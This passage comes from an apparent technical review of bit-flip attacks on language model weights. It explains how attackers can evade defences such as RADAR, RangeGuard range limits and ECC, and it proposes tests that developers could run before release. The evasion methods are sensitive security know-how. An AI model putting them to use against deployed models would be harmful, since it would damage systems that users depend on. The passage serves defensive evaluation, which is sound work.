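| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 12,264 | 12,197 |

RADAR is easy to defeat because a second flip can cancel the first one's effect on the signature. Rotation raises the number of flips needed to reproduce the original attack's damage to the thousands shown in the table, but fewer flips can still harm a protected model. In the guided search, 79 flips were enough to push the perplexity of the protected OPT-125M above 100, though this was milder damage than the original attack caused.

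Range limits have a more basic weakness, because an attacker can choose bit flips that keep the changed values within the limits. The four-range version of RangeGuard, for instance, would not detect the flip from 0.02 to 0.32 in the earlier SBFA example, since both values are in the lowest range.

Yan and colleagues tested a similar limit against *BitHydra*, their attack that makes models give very long answers. They clipped each layer's weights to their original range. This helped most in a DeepSeek-R1 model, but 79% of its answers still reached the length limit. When they instead trained the models further to move the critical bits, answers still averaged more than 1,775 tokens, compared with a few hundred before the attack.

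Rotation has the best experimental support against an informed attacker, though only for the weights it covers. A cryptographic hash should also work against one, because finding other weights with the same hash is impractical, but it detects damage only afterwards. Checksums and repeated first tokens have the same limitation, although they can catch a fault before the user sees the answer. ECC doesn't depend on secrecy and prevents harm from single flips, but an attacker who can flip several nearby bits may get past it.

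### What a developer could measure before release

A developer could test the exact version it will deploy, including the number format and defences. Results from a half-precision model are a poor guide to an INT8 one, and an attack chosen for the unprotected model may miss weaknesses that the defence introduces. The search for critical parameters should cover scales, normalisation weights and the final matrix as well as the large matrices.

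To test worst-case damage, the developer could look for activation spikes, zero the weights that cause them, and mask highly ranked neurons both singly and together. Masking them together matters because some models, such as Llama-3.2-1B, collapse only when several critical neurons fail at once. The developer could also run a guided bit-flip search and report the fewest flips found to ruin the model. The report should include how long the search ran, since a short search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

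Random trials show how often accidental damage is serious. The share of runs that fail and the worst result are useful alongside the average. A developer needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

An average can also hide one fragile part of a model. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the keys and values that Phi-3.5-mini stores for earlier tokens. Across all layers, accuracy on ARC fell from 85.20% to 84.42%. It was 82.50% when the faults were confined to layer 8 and 73.33% when they were confined to layer 9.

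Each test of damage should include written answers as well as multiple choice. The developer could ask the same questions in both formats and record how many answers are wrong, repetitive, empty or unfinished. Liu and Chen tested rotation only with perplexity and multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether a protected model under attack could write a long solution to a mathematics problem.

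A defence's effect on speed needs testing on the hardware that will run the model. In Liu and Chen's tests, RADAR slowed prompt processing by less than 5% in every model but more than doubled the time per generated token in the two largest.
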